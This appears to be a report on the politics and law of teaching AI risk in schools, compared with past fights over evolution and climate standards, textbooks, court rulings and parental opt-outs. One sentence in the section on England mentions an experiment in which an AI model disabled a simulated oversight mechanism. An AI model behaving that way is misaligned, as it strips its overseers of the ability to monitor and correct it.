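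Democrats worry more about AI than Republicans do, although majorities of both think it is moving too fast. In a survey of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans held that view (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap on how serious the risks are, with 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans calling them very serious.

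Democrats and Republicans differ less over loss of control than over environmental harm and competition with other countries. About eight in ten adults say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Labow found similar shares in both parties. A lesson on the electricity that data centres use might therefore be more divisive than one on whether people can switch an AI system off, though the second sounds far more alarming.

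Parents' views on AI in schools hardly differ by party. The National Parents Union found Republican and Democratic parents within four percentage points of each other on every technology policy it tested. The Institute for Family Studies found about three-to-one support for a pause among Republicans and similarly strong support among Democrats. The two organizations want rather different things from schools, so their agreement is more convincing than either result alone.

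Climate change shows how quickly the parties can divide over an issue. The gap between them was close to zero in 1997 and about 35 points eleven years later. On AI, the gap is already above 20 points on both speed and seriousness, though the questions differ, so the comparison is loose.

### Who gains or loses from lessons on AI risk

AI companies have the most obvious interest in what schools teach about AI. They gain confident customers from lessons on using chatbots well, but lessons on loss of control may produce voters who want the companies regulated. Not all of the companies resist warnings as the oil industry did. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) note in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that even leaders of companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. A company that has asked for a slowdown would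 look foolish if it funded leaflets for teachers that dismissed the risks, but it might willingly fund lessons in which its own safety work solves the problem.

Lessons on AI risk would give safety campaigners a large audience that will soon be able to vote. But if parents come to see the lessons as recruitment for a political cause, a school board might remove all the material, including the uncontroversial parts.

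Teachers' unions have a stake in who trains teachers and who makes decisions about AI. Vilcarino (2026) reports in *Educators Feel Confident They Can Teach About AI. What Do Parents Think?* that the American Federation of Teachers has partnered with major AI developers and aims to train 400,000 teachers to use AI in the classroom. The partnership brings the union resources, but critics can easily ask whether teachers who learned about AI from its makers will be frank about its dangers. In Britain, nine education unions want educators at the centre of decisions on AI. NEU's *Parents back unions' urgent call to make education staff central* cites polling in which 80 percent of parents trust educators with those decisions and 56 percent trust government and regulators.

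Parents' groups gain members and attention from a fight over AI, whichever side they take. Their positions on the industry can also be mixed. The National Parents Union wants AI taught, but in *Parents Demand Real AI Guardrails* (2026) it attacked a federal bill on children's online safety as a legal shield for technology companies.

### Whether the subject will polarise

Those who expect AI to polarise can point to Donald Trump. Ortutay and Sanders report that he has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage, and that 67 percent of adults disapprove of his handling of AI. If he and other Republican leaders keep arguing against a slowdown, Republican voters may come to see warnings about AI as an attack on their side. Opinion on AI in schools has shifted within a year, so party leaders may be able to move it further. A lesson on loss of control also leads pupils to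 ask what the government should do, and a teacher who answers will be taking a position in a political dispute.

The case against starts with how little either party owns the issue. Labow found that 23 percent of adults trust the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trust the Republicans more and 39 percent trust neither. There is plenty of worry to go round, too. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86 percent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. An industry campaign to spread doubt would also have unpopular backers, since 74 percent of adults have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. (This is only partial protection. Oil companies did much of their persuading through think tanks and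 other groups with more appealing names.)

Lessons on everyday harms seem less likely to become contested. Parents in both parties already want children protected from bad uses of AI, and nobody has much to gain by defending false citations or deepfakes of classmates. Lessons on misuse are probably fairly uncontroversial too, because 52 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33 percent worried more about AI agents acting on their own. The reception of lessons on loss of control is harder to predict and may depend on whether Congress splits along party lines over a specific law, as it did over limits on emissions.

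A local fight can start without a national one, however. Sex education had majority support when its opponents won seats on Anaheim's school board, and 85 percent support for teaching "AI safety" wouldn't stop a few dozen determined parents from filling a board meeting. For now, those parents would have trouble finding a passage on AI risk to read aloud, but Maryland's AI literacy standards, due by June 2027, may provide one.

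## How boards put content into standards and textbooks

A committee will draft any mention of loss of control in Maryland's AI literacy standards, and many people will be able to change it before any teacher reads it. The committee sends its draft to the state board, which hears from the public and then votes. As Arold describes, it is usually clear by the time of the hearings who is lobbying. In disputes over evolution, the National Center for Science Education, which campaigns for teaching it, has often opposed the Discovery Institute. After the vote, publishers revise textbooks and officials revise the state tests. Florida adopted new science standards in 2008, gave districts a year to align lessons with them, and required evolution on the state's tests from 2012.

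When standards change depends heavily on elections and terms of office. Voters may change their minds about evolution in a single year, but the standards won't change until enough board members do. Where a governor appoints the board, the timing depends on the governor's four-year term. Where voters elect it, different districts often vote in different years. In West Virginia, members can serve for up to nine years. Drafting and hearings can add months or years. A board may therefore vote on standards long after the public mood that produced its majority has passed.

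### Four votes in Kansas

In Kansas, three board members rewrote science standards that a committee of 27 science educators had spent a year drafting. The committee finished its fifth draft in July 1999. Half of the ten board members were conservatives, who thought the draft gave evolution too much attention. Two of them formed a subcommittee with a moderate, Harold Voth, and wrote their own version. Some of the other members hadn't known the subcommittee existed, according to the National Center for Science Education's *Creationist Tornado Rips Evolution out of Kansas Science Standards* (1999).

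The subcommittee removed the Big Bang and a section on how changes accumulate over time, which had used evolution as an example. In the glossary, the drafters had defined science as the search for "natural explanations" of the world. The subcommittee changed this to "logical explanations" and cut the word "well-substantiated" from the definition of a theory. Someone who believes that God created each species separately can call that belief logical but can't easily call it natural, so the new definition of science left room for creationism.

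At the last public forum, about 60 people had one minute each to speak, and most of them opposed teaching evolution. The subcommittee maintained that 95 percent of the original draft was intact. One of the drafters replied that if he dissected a heart, 95 percent of the body would be the same too, but the body wouldn't work. The next day Voth sided with the conservatives, and their version passed six to four. He said most of the people who had contacted him wanted that version.

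Local boards in Kansas could still choose to teach evolution. But the state tests would now leave it out, as a later report by the National Center for Science Education pointed out, so teachers who were short of time had a reason to skip it.

Voters then changed the board three more times, and each time the board changed the standards. The timeline in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Science standards evolve again* shows that the board's votes on the standards closely followed the Republican primaries. In August 2000, two members who had supported the new standards lost their primaries, and a critic of the standards won the seat of a third supporter, who was retiring. The new members took office in January 2001, and five weeks later the board voted seven to three to restore evolution. The restored text required twelfth-grade pupils to "understand the major concepts of the theory of biological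 evolution," according to AIP's *Biological and Cosmological Evolution Adopted in Kansas Education Standards* (2001).

Conservatives tied the Kansas school board by winning two seats in the 2002 primaries, then gained a majority with another seat in 2004. In November 2005 that majority approved standards that described aspects of evolution as "controversial" (Cavanagh, 2005, *Kansas Approves Standards Critical of Evolution*). Most of the 26 members of the drafting committee had objected over the summer, according to United Press International's *Evolution still being debated in Kansas* (2005). Moderates won two seats in the 2006 primaries, and the board reversed itself again in February 2007.

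According to the National Center for Science Education, the two Republicans who made the 2007 reversal possible argued mainly that a board that asks experts to write standards should respect what they write. This argument is useful because a politician can accept it without taking a position on human origins.

The 2005 standards may never have reached many classrooms. They lasted 15 months, and the superintendent in Wichita said his district hadn't changed its books or curriculum. "If you wait long enough, this too shall pass," he added. Schools can reasonably ignore a board that keeps reversing itself, even when it gets the science right.

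### Three words in Florida and an "all sides" rule in Texas

Florida's 1996 standards avoided the word "evolution" and referred instead to "change over time". In 2007 the state gathered 61 scientists, teachers, engineers and others to write a replacement that used the word. The draft drew thousands of comments, and at least 11 of the 67 county school boards passed resolutions against it, Cavanagh (2008) reported in *Fla. Panel's Evolution Vote Hailed*. At a hearing in Orlando eight days before the vote, opponents of the draft's treatment of evolution outnumbered supporters by about two to one, according to the National Center for Science Education's *The e-word arrives in Florida*.

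One of the drafters suggested the compromise, which was to put the words "scientific theory of" before "evolution". For consistency, officials also added them before plate tectonics and other theories, and put "law of" before gravity. The board adopted this version by four votes to three. Roberto Martinez voted against it because he thought the new phrase watered the standards down, and Donna Callaway did so because she thought the standards discouraged criticism of evolution. Callaway had also proposed an "academic freedom" clause explicitly permitting teachers to discuss such criticism, but nobody seconded her motion, according to Religion Clause's *Florida Adopts New Science Standards Calling For Teaching of Evolution* (2008).

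Many scientists disliked the compromise because "theory" means a hunch in everyday speech, but they still seem to have gained more than they gave up. The standards kept a sentence calling evolution "the fundamental concept underlying all of biology", and Florida had one of the three largest increases between 2000 and 2009 on the index of evolution coverage that Arold uses.

In Texas, opponents of evolution lost two votes and then won one with milder wording. For about 20 years, Texas had expected pupils to critique scientific explanations for their "strengths and weaknesses". The rule applied to all of science, but in 2003 some board members used it only against the evolution chapters in new biology textbooks. Their colleague Patricia Hardy said that if they applied it to everything, "we'd need a crane to carry the books to the schools," according to the National Center for Science Education.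 Such phrases became more useful to opponents of evolution after a federal judge ruled against the Dover school board's intelligent design policy in 2005.

The scientists and teachers who drafted the 2009 standards left the phrase out. The board's chairman, Don McLeroy, wanted to restore it but, according to Arold, lost the vote eight to seven. A proposal that pupils weigh the "sufficiency or insufficiency" of central parts of the theory failed by the same margin. Cavanagh (2009) reported in *Retooled Texas Standards Raise Unease Among Science Groups* that the board then voted 13 to 2 that pupils should examine "all sides of the scientific evidence". The board also asked pupils to evaluate explanations of the cell's complexity. Advocates of intelligent design regard that complexity as evidence for their view.

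Another edit removed the age of the universe, "about 14 billion years", so pupils would learn about "estimates" without a number. The National Center for Science Education's *A setback for science education in Texas* quotes McLeroy as crying out during the meeting, "Somebody's got to stand up to experts!"

Newspapers disagreed about who had won. The Dallas Morning News reported that conservatives had lost another battle over evolution, while the Wall Street Journal's headline was "Texas Opens Classroom Door for Evolution Doubts." Texas had one of the three largest falls on Arold's index, so the Journal's account was probably more accurate. The phrase that looked worst was gone, but several edits that each looked minor had considerably weakened the standards.

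### Climate change in Wyoming, West Virginia and Idaho

In April 2013, representatives of 26 states, together with scientists and educators, published the Next Generation Science Standards, a model that any state could adopt, edit or ignore. The standards covered climate change, including the human contribution, from middle school onwards. *Climate Change Education in the United States* (Goodwin, 2016), a master's thesis that compared state standards, lists 18 states and the District of Columbia as having adopted the model by August 2016.

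Wyoming's science standards were ten years old when a committee of specialists unanimously recommended replacing them with the Next Generation Science Standards. The state board asked the committee to present climate change as a theory and to add the benefits of mineral extraction. In March 2014 the legislature forbade the board to spend money on "any review or adoption" of the new standards. Matt Teeters, who co-wrote the ban, complained that the standards "handle global warming as settled science," according to the National Center for Science Education's *Wyoming blocks NGSS over climate*.

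The ban was a footnote in the state budget. An earlier version would have stopped the board from adopting any new science standards, and a Democrat wrote the narrower text as a compromise (Morones, 2014, *Wyoming Measure Blocks Adoption of Common Science Standards*). Senator Chris Rothfuss later recalled that it passed without debate in a busy week when people were tired. The board was so offended that it voted 10 to 1 to stop work on science standards until lawmakers withdrew the ban (Associated Press, *Science Curriculum Hearings Suspended*). Lawmakers withdrew it in March 2015.

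Wyoming then wrote its own version, which does not say that humans cause climate change. Wyoming Public Media's *Taking A Look At Wyoming Science Standards, Then And Now* describes how a task force of parents, teachers and scientists replaced an example in which more greenhouse gas warms the planet with one in which less of it cools the planet and makes glaciers grow. The new example is a strange choice for a state whose glaciers are shrinking, though it is accurate and describes what happens at the start of an ice age.

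In West Virginia, board member Wade Linger got the standards changed twice. The model standards had middle school pupils ask what caused "the rise in global temperature" over the past century. In December 2014, at Linger's urging, the board changed "rise" to "rise and fall". Scientists and teachers protested, the story made national news, and in January the board restored the original wording and invited comments. Loewus (2015) reported in *West Virginia Amends Science Standards, Again, to Reflect Doubt on Climate Change* that more than 7,000 comments arrived, about 70 times the usual number, and that nearly 6,500 favoured the original.

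In April the board changed the text again anyway, replacing "rise" with "change" and adding a reference to "natural forces" to a high school debate about greenhouse gases. Since January, a member who sided with Linger had filled a vacancy, and an opponent of his edits had left the board. The National Center for Science Education's *Science standards adopted in West Virginia* quotes one of the group's staff as calling the new edits "mostly harmless". That seems right, although the word "change" doesn't show pupils whether temperatures rose or fell.

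Idaho had not updated its science standards since 2001. In February 2017, the state House education committee cut five of the 375 new standards, including the one on rising temperatures that had caused trouble in West Virginia. Senators asked their House colleagues to reconsider, without success. The Spokesman-Review explained that the senators gave in because the standards were a temporary rule, and Idaho would have gone back to the 2001 standards if the two chambers had disagreed.

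The drafters tried again the following year. All 28 speakers at the House committee's hearings supported the full standards, as did 995 of the 1,000 people who gave feedback in 2017, according to Idaho Education News. The committee still voted 12 to 4 to remove one standard and more than a dozen pages of supporting material. Some lawmakers objected that the lessons would "spoon feed" pupils the conclusion that people cause most of the warming. But the procedure was different this time, and the Senate committee's decision to approve the standards with climate change intact took precedence over the House committee's, Education Week (2018) reported.

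These results should discourage campaigners who plan to win by sending in comments. About 93 percent of comments in West Virginia and more than 99 percent in Idaho favoured the full text, but officials cut it anyway. In Florida, most speakers at the Orlando hearing opposed the treatment of evolution that the board then adopted. Officials have some reason to discount comments, because the people who send them are not a random sample. Public pressure did work in West Virginia in January 2015, but only until April. The longer-lasting reversals came from new board members in Kansas and a more favourable procedure in Idaho.

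### Textbooks and the publishers' caution

Most textbooks avoided evolution well before Tennessee banned it. Only about a quarter of the biology textbooks published between 1900 and 1919 mentioned evolution, and none covered human evolution, according to research that Arold cites. In the 1920s, while legislators were debating bans, the share covering human evolution rose to about a third. Some publishers did retreat, including the publisher of the textbook that Scopes had used, which released a new edition with a softer treatment of evolution after his trial.

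Self-censorship is hard to measure because publishers rarely announce what they leave out. Some of the early authors may have feared losing sales, and others may have preferred to write about other topics. But publishers have a clear commercial reason for caution. Producing a separate book for every state costs money, so they tend to write for the biggest customers and sell the same book elsewhere. Cavanagh reported in 2009 that publishers tended to follow Texas's standards in books for other states because Texas was such a large part of the market. Cynthia Dunbar, a Texas board member, told him "We gave a very clear direction" and expected publishers to follow the new text.

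A vote by the Texas State Board of Education can change what pupils read in a small state whose own board has never discussed the subject. If one large state objects to a paragraph and no other state insists on keeping it, the cheapest solution for the publisher is to delete it from every state's edition.

The Texas board used this power over climate change in 2023. Eighth-grade standards would soon require the topic for the first time, though pupils only had to describe how human activities "can" influence the climate (Texas Tribune (2023)). During the review, one Republican board member asked whether pupils should learn about the benefits of burning fossil fuels. On 17 November the board rejected seven of the 12 science textbooks proposed for that grade. The Texas Tribune reported that it rejected most of them because they included policy solutions for climate change or because the company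 that produced them had an environmental, social and governance policy. Reviewers had also scored some of them lower on how well they matched the standards.

The second of those reasons is an objection to the publisher's corporate policies, not to anything a child would read. The publisher can't address it by changing the textbook, for example by deleting a page on carbon taxes.

Publishers also had a chance to bargain. Three days before the final vote, the board withheld preliminary approval from more than half of the 22 competing publishers, according to the Texas Freedom Network's *Texas State Board of Education Moves To Censor or Reject Science Textbooks* (2023). The network, a campaign group, described the vote as pressure on publishers to change their content. The National Center for Science Education's *Disappointing decisions on science textbooks from the Texas state board of education*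 names McGraw-Hill and Accelerate Learning among those the board struck off that day. Both were on the final list that Douglas and Vu (2023) reported. The two companies may have agreed to changes, but their inclusion doesn't prove it.

Texas probably has less influence over textbooks than it did in 2009. Its list is now only a recommendation to districts, digital editions are easier to customise, and many teachers assemble their own lessons. But a district that wants to avoid an argument can still buy from the list.

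### Wording that survives a vote

The phrases that survived were mostly ones both sides could accept as true, such as that temperatures have changed, that human activities can influence the climate, and that evolution is a scientific theory. Phrases whose purpose was obvious did worse. "Rise and fall" lasted about a month in West Virginia, and "strengths and weaknesses" failed in Texas partly because everyone knew by then what it was for. Deletions also tended to draw press coverage and then be reversed, as in Kansas and Idaho.

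Explanations of how something works get through the standards process more easily than statements about who is to blame. Goodwin compared 33 sets of standards, counting the Next Generation model as one, and found the carbon cycle in 28 of them but the human effect on climate in only 16. Many pupils therefore learn how carbon moves between air, plants and oceans without learning why there is now so much of it in the air. The equivalent for AI would be a standard that covers how a model learns from examples but not what could go wrong when the model is powerful.

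Boards also like to balance a danger with a benefit. Wyoming's board wanted the benefits of mineral extraction acknowledged, and the Texas board member wanted the same for fossil fuels. People drafting AI standards have less reason to worry about such requests, since AI has plenty of both risks and opportunities and the OECD's framework already pairs them. They should be more careful about remedies, because a standard that has pupils study why some experts want to slow AI development is close to the kind of policy content that the Texas board rejected.

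Hedged wording would distort teaching about AI less than it distorted teaching about climate change. The word "can" understates what scientists know about human activity and warming. But "AI systems can produce false answers" is correct, and "people could lose control of AI" fairly describes a danger whose likelihood experts dispute. A drafter can therefore write a cautious sentence about loss of control without misleading anyone, whereas the Wyoming task force could not do the same for climate change.

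### Where to put AI, and for how long

Before anyone argues about a sentence on AI risk, officials have to decide which subject it belongs to. That decision determines who writes the draft and who comes to the hearing.

Maryland chose computer science and workforce preparation. Computing teachers and people who know what employers want will probably draft the standards in those subjects, and few angry parents are likely to attend the hearings. But nobody on such a committee has an obvious reason to bring up loss of control over AI.

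Science standards have more prestige, and every pupil takes science. But campaigners on evolution and climate change already know how to fight over them, and adding AI would have to wait until those fights end. In Idaho, a dispute over five standards put the other 370 at risk.

Putting AI risk in health classes would bring in parents who have opinions about sex education and may be used to a right to withdraw their children. The 1999 Kansas draft science standards noted that parents could excuse a child from sex education but not from science merely because they disagreed with it. The political parties are most likely to take an interest in the wording if the topic is put in civics.

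A state could divide the subject among courses, covering AI errors in computing, companion apps in health, and loss of control in civics. If opponents got one passage removed, the others would remain. But three committees would have to agree on what AI is, and each might assume that another was covering the difficult part.

Whichever subject a state chooses, the text will go out of date. Florida took 12 years to replace its 1996 science standards, Texas took 11 to replace its 1998 standards, and Idaho took about 17 to settle on a successor to its 2001 standards. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a state that had finished its standards that spring and kept to a ten-year cycle would first mention chatbots in 2032. If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete alone kept doubling every seven months, it would double 17 times in those ten years, so it would be unwise for a state standard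 to list what AI can't do.

One solution is to keep the standards general and put the examples in guidance that officials can update without a vote. But lawmakers may attack explanatory material as readily as the standards themselves, as they did with the supporting pages in Idaho. More frequent revision would keep the text current, but each revision is another opportunity to remove something. Maryland's AI collaborative will face this choice when it recommends how the state should update its standards.

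A standard written to last might have pupils "explain why experts disagree about whether people could lose control of AI". It names the danger without making a forecast or recommending a policy. But it would be easy to weaken, because a board member could propose replacing "lose control of AI" with "misuse technology", and many people at the hearing would take the change for a minor edit.

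## What courts have decided about lessons and opt-outs

People who lose a vote on standards or textbooks can still sue. In the United States, they have sued over what public schools may teach and whether parents may withdraw their children from lessons. Courts decide the first kind of dispute under the First Amendment's Establishment Clause, which bars government from establishing a religion and so limits what schools can teach. They decide the second under the Free Exercise Clause, which protects religious practice and since 2025 has given some parents a right to take a child out of a lesson. Neither clause is much help to someone whose objection has nothing to do with religion.

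### From banning evolution to demanding equal time

In 1925 Tennessee made it a crime for public school teachers to deny the biblical account of creation and teach that humans descended from "a lower order of animals". The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) advertised for a teacher willing to test the law. Business owners in Dayton wanted the publicity and recruited John Scopes. The jury took about nine minutes to convict him, and the judge fined him $100.

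Tennessee's supreme court upheld the law in 1927. It reasoned that the state, as Scopes's employer, could tell him what not to teach. It also thought the law favoured no religion, because nobody had to teach anything in evolution's place. But it overturned the conviction because the trial judge had set the fine, and only a jury could set one above $50. Scopes then had nothing to appeal, and the law stayed in force until 1967.

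Arkansas voters passed a similar ban in 1928. It caused little trouble until Little Rock's schools adopted a biology textbook with a chapter on evolution, and Susan Epperson, a teacher there, risked dismissal if she used it. In *Epperson v. Arkansas* (1968), the US Supreme Court struck down the ban because a state may not tailor its teaching to the doctrines of a religious group. Arkansas had singled out one part of biology, apparently only because that part conflicted with a reading of Genesis. Justice Hugo Black suggested that a state might still be free to drop the whole subject of human origins as too controversial.

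When opponents of evolution could no longer keep it out of schools, they tried to have creation taught alongside it. A 1981 Arkansas law required "balanced treatment" for creation science, which its supporters presented as scientific evidence for a recent earth and a worldwide flood. Many of the plaintiffs who challenged the law were clergy, including the Methodist minister William McLean. In *McLean v. Arkansas* (1982), Judge William Overton ruled that creation science was religion. He found that it relied on supernatural intervention, that it couldn't be tested, and that its supporters wouldn't give it up whatever the evidence. The state didn't appeal, so the ruling set no precedent for other states.

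Louisiana had a similar law, which required schools that taught evolution to teach creation science too. The state said this protected academic freedom. In *Edwards v. Aguillard* (1987), the Supreme Court rejected that explanation by seven votes to two, because teachers could already present any scientific theory and the law reduced their freedom. The majority concluded that the law's real purpose was to promote a religious belief. But it added that schools could teach a variety of scientific theories about origins if they did so for a clear secular purpose, which gave opponents of evolution a reason to look for a theory that didn't mention God.

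### Stickers in Georgia and a statement in Dover

Some school boards tried a milder approach, teaching evolution with a warning. In 2002 the board of Cobb County, near Atlanta, put stickers in its science textbooks describing evolution as "a theory, not a fact" and urging pupils to keep an open mind. In *Selman v. Cobb County School District* (2005), Judge Clarence Cooper accepted that the board wanted to encourage critical thinking, but ordered the stickers removed because an informed observer would think the board was siding with religious objectors. An appeals court set his ruling aside in 2006 because of gaps in the evidence, and the board then settled and promised not to use such stickers again. The case therefore left no binding rule.

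Dover, a small school district in Pennsylvania, went further and named an alternative to evolution. In 2004 Bill Buckingham, who led the board's curriculum committee, complained that a proposed biology textbook was full of Darwinism and wanted creationism taught as well. On 18 October the board voted six to three that pupils would learn of "gaps/problems in Darwin's theory" and of intelligent design, according to the ruling in *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* (2005). Two of the three members who voted against it, a married couple, resigned that night.

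The board then told teachers to read pupils a statement before lessons on evolution. According to the Pew Research Center's *District Court Contends that Dover, Pa., Challenge to Teaching Evolution*, the statement called evolution a "theory" with gaps and described intelligent design as an explanation that "differs from Darwin's view." It also referred pupils to *Of Pandas and People*, an intelligent design textbook. The science teachers refused to read the statement, so administrators read it to the classes instead.

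Eleven parents sued, and Judge John E. Jones III heard the case without a jury. The trial lasted six weeks and ended on 4 November 2005, according to the ACLU, whose lawyers helped represent the parents. Some of the most damaging evidence came from old drafts of *Of Pandas and People*. Soon after the *Edwards* ruling, "design proponents" replaced "creationists" throughout the book, and one botched edit left "cdesign proponentsists". The board had also received 60 copies of the book as an anonymous gift. Buckingham had collected money for them at his church, and he and the board's president were not fully frank about this under oath.

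Four days after the trial ended, Dover's voters replaced all eight board members who were up for election with opponents of the policy.

Judge Jones ruled for the parents on 20 December. He concluded that intelligent design was a form of creationism, not science, and that board members had lied to hide their religious motives. Jones, a George W. Bush nominee, expected critics to call him an activist judge. In a passage reprinted in JURIST's *'Intelligent design' ruling* (2005), he instead blamed "the activism of an ill-informed faction on a school board" and a law firm that wanted a test case.

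The new board did not appeal. It dropped the policy and paid $1 million towards the parents' legal costs. Because no higher court reviewed the ruling, it had legal force only in the federal court district covering central Pennsylvania (Education Week, 2005). Still, Cavanagh (2006) reported in *Possible Road Map Seen in Dover Case* that legal observers saw it as a guide for schools defending the teaching of evolution. After the ruling, opponents mostly stopped naming an alternative and instead pushed for criticism of evolution in lessons, including through state laws that protect teachers who offer it.

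The judge ended the Dover policy, but the voters would have ended it within weeks anyway. The ruling had more effect on school boards elsewhere, which could now see that copying Dover might cost them a million dollars.

### How a praying football coach changed the test

Judges in these later cases relied on a test from *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971). A law had to have a secular purpose, its main effect could not be to advance or inhibit religion, and it could not entangle government too closely with religion. Courts also came to ask whether a reasonable observer would think the government was endorsing a religion. Louisiana lost because its law had a religious purpose, Cobb County because it appeared to endorse religion, and Dover on both grounds.

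In *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022), the Supreme Court sided with a public school football coach who prayed on the field after games. The majority said it had abandoned the *Lemon* and endorsement tests and told judges to look to "historical practices and understandings" instead. It also found that the coach had not coerced pupils into praying.

A historical test is hard to apply to biology lessons. The majority in *Edwards* pointed out that free public schools hardly existed when the founders wrote the Constitution, so there is no early practice to consult. But the Court has not overruled *Epperson* or *Edwards*, and its 2025 decision on opt-outs quotes *Edwards* on how much power schools have over children. A state that ordered every biology teacher to teach creation would probably still lose, because children have to attend school. A sticker like Cobb County's would have a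 better chance than it did in 2005, because the main argument against it was that it endorsed religion.

### Why the evolution rulings barely affect climate or AI lessons

All of these schools and states lost because a court thought they were promoting religion. Otherwise, American judges give officials wide freedom over the curriculum, even to make poor choices.

In 2001 the Texas State Board of Education refused to approve *Environmental Science*, a textbook by Daniel Chiras that conservative groups had attacked as hostile to free enterprise. Chiras and a pupil's parent sued. A federal appeals court ruled against them in *Chiras v. Miller* (2005), holding that a state's choice of textbooks is the government's own speech and that pupils have no constitutional right to a particular book. The board did not have to prove that the book's science was wrong.

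If a state removed loss of control from its AI standards because technology companies had lobbied against it, supporters of the lessons would therefore have no claim under the Establishment Clause. They might have one, with *Epperson* as a useful precedent, if legislators said on the record that only God can create minds and that schools must not suggest otherwise.

People who want AI risk kept out of schools would have just as much difficulty. Some might argue that fear of AI is itself a religion because it predicts an apocalypse. Parents in Alabama made a similar argument in the 1980s, and a judge agreed that 44 textbooks promoted a religion called secular humanism and banned them. In *Smith v. Board of School Commissioners of Mobile County* (1987), an appeals court reversed him, ruling that a book doesn't become religious by leaving God out or by agreeing with some people's beliefs.

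### England's duty of political balance

In England, sections 406 and 407 of the Education Act 1996 require schools to forbid "the promotion of partisan political views" in teaching and to take reasonable steps to offer pupils a balanced presentation when political issues come up. Similar rules apply to academies.

In 2007 the government sent every state secondary school a copy of *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's film about climate change. Stuart Dimmock, a school governor with two sons in state schools, went to court to stop it. According to Fox News, he belonged to a small political group called the New Party and accused the government of "brainwashing" children. In *Dimmock v Secretary of State for Education & Skills* (Burton, 2007), the judge accepted the government's expert evidence that Gore's account was "broadly accurate". But both sides agreed that the film was political as well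 as scientific, because it urged people to support particular policies.

Burton read "partisan" as one-sided and "balanced" as "fair and dispassionate". Dimmock's lawyer wanted equal airtime for opposing views. Burton rejected this, saying that a teacher could, for example, deal very briefly with the theory that the moon is made of green cheese. He also ruled that schools may show a partisan film as long as they don't promote its views, because otherwise a history teacher couldn't show Nazi propaganda to a class studying it.

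He then compared the film with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, and identified nine "errors", a word he put in quotation marks. Gore suggested that the sea might soon rise by up to seven metres, which the IPCC expected to take millennia. He said people had evacuated Pacific islands for New Zealand, but there was no evidence of this. He described polar bears drowning as they swam long distances for ice, but the only study either side could find reported that four bears had drowned in a storm. The other six concerned the shutdown of an Atlantic current, the match between carbon dioxide and past temperatures, the snows of Kilimanjaro, Lake Chad, Hurricane Katrina and coral reefs.

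The government rewrote its guidance for teachers and agreed to send every school a printed copy. In the new notes, it corrected the errors without dismissing the danger. For example, it explained that a seven-metre rise in sea level would take millennia, but that even small rises could flood many millions more people every year by the 2080s. It also dropped a question asking pupils what pressures people could put on politicians. Burton found that the government would have broken the law without these changes. Since it had made them, he issued no order except on costs, and schools could show the film.

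A film about AI catastrophe would probably get similar treatment. Burton accepted that a scientific hypothesis is not a political view merely because some political groups doubt it. A teacher could therefore show the laboratory experiment in which a model disabled a simulated oversight mechanism without presenting an opposing view. If the film also called for a halt to AI development, the school would have to present opposing views fairly. Burton also found it useful to ask whether a film demonises opponents, or assumes certain consequences and then presents one response as the only moral one, and a film about AI catastrophe could easily do both.

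The film would be harder to correct than Gore's was. Burton could check Gore's film against the IPCC's findings, which Dimmock's lawyer accepted for the hearing as the scientific consensus. The closest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, which found no such consensus on loss of control. A guidance note could still use the report to correct a claim that extinction is certain, or a claim in a company's film that the danger is imaginary. But the film's critics would deserve more time than supporters of a baseless theory, because many critics are experts.

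### When parents want a child excused

For decades, American parents who wanted a child excused from lessons on religious grounds usually lost in court. In *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education* (1987), fundamentalist Christian families in Tennessee objected to material in a series of school readers, including evolution, biographies of women who had achievements outside the home, and exercises that encouraged imagination beyond what scripture authorises. A federal appeals court ruled that the school didn't have to excuse the children, because it required them to read about ideas but not to believe or affirm them.

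Another appeals court took the same approach in *Parker v. Hurley* (2008). Two families in Lexington, Massachusetts, objected to picture books about same-sex couples, including one about a prince who marries another prince. The judges found that the school had exposed the children to an idea their parents disliked but had not tried to make them change their faith.

The U.S. Supreme Court changed this in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025). Montgomery County, Maryland, had added storybooks with gay and transgender characters to its elementary English lessons in 2022. It let parents withdraw their children at first, but stopped in 2023 because the absences were disrupting classes. Christian and Muslim parents sued. The Court sided with them six to three and granted a temporary order requiring the district to warn them before it used the books and to excuse their children.

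Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that a school burdens parents' religious exercise when it requires instruction that poses "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs they want to pass on. He took that phrase from *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which Amish parents won the right to end their children's schooling after eighth grade. Judges must consider the parents' particular beliefs, the lesson, the children's ages, and whether the school presents the material neutrally or presses pupils to agree. If they find such a burden, the school must show that refusing opt-outs is narrowly tailored to an interest "of the highest order". Montgomery County couldn't show that, partly because it already let parents withdraw children from its sex education unit.

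The Court did not order the county to remove any books. Alito wrote that the parents were not asking to "micromanage the public school curriculum". In *Parents' Rights and the Power to Opt Out* (Education Law Association, 2026), the education scholar Christopher Thomas reads the decision as depending heavily on whether a lesson describes views or prescribes them. On that reading, parents have a much weaker claim if a teacher says that people disagree about marriage than if the teacher tells a child which side is right.

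Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, thought almost anything could meet the new test. She predicted that schools would drop material to avoid objections, starting with books about gay families, and said that evolution, Marie Curie's work and the history of vaccines could be next. In the National Center for Science Education's *Will a new Supreme Court decision encourage opting out of evolution?*, Glenn Branch explains that excusing pupils from evolution wouldn't work. Classrooms would need "revolving doors" because the subject comes up so often in biology, from cells to genetics.

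Justice Clarence Thomas, who joined the majority, wrote separately that sex education for young children was too new to override parents' long-standing rights. Sotomayor replied in a footnote that this reasoning could also hold back lessons on computer literacy and robotics. Thomas answered in a footnote of his own that a compulsory curriculum may violate religious freedom "no matter how practically useful" it is. Lessons on losing control of AI are newer than any of these subjects, so his approach would count against a school that made them compulsory, though no other justice joined his opinion.

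### What judges have done since *Mahmoud*

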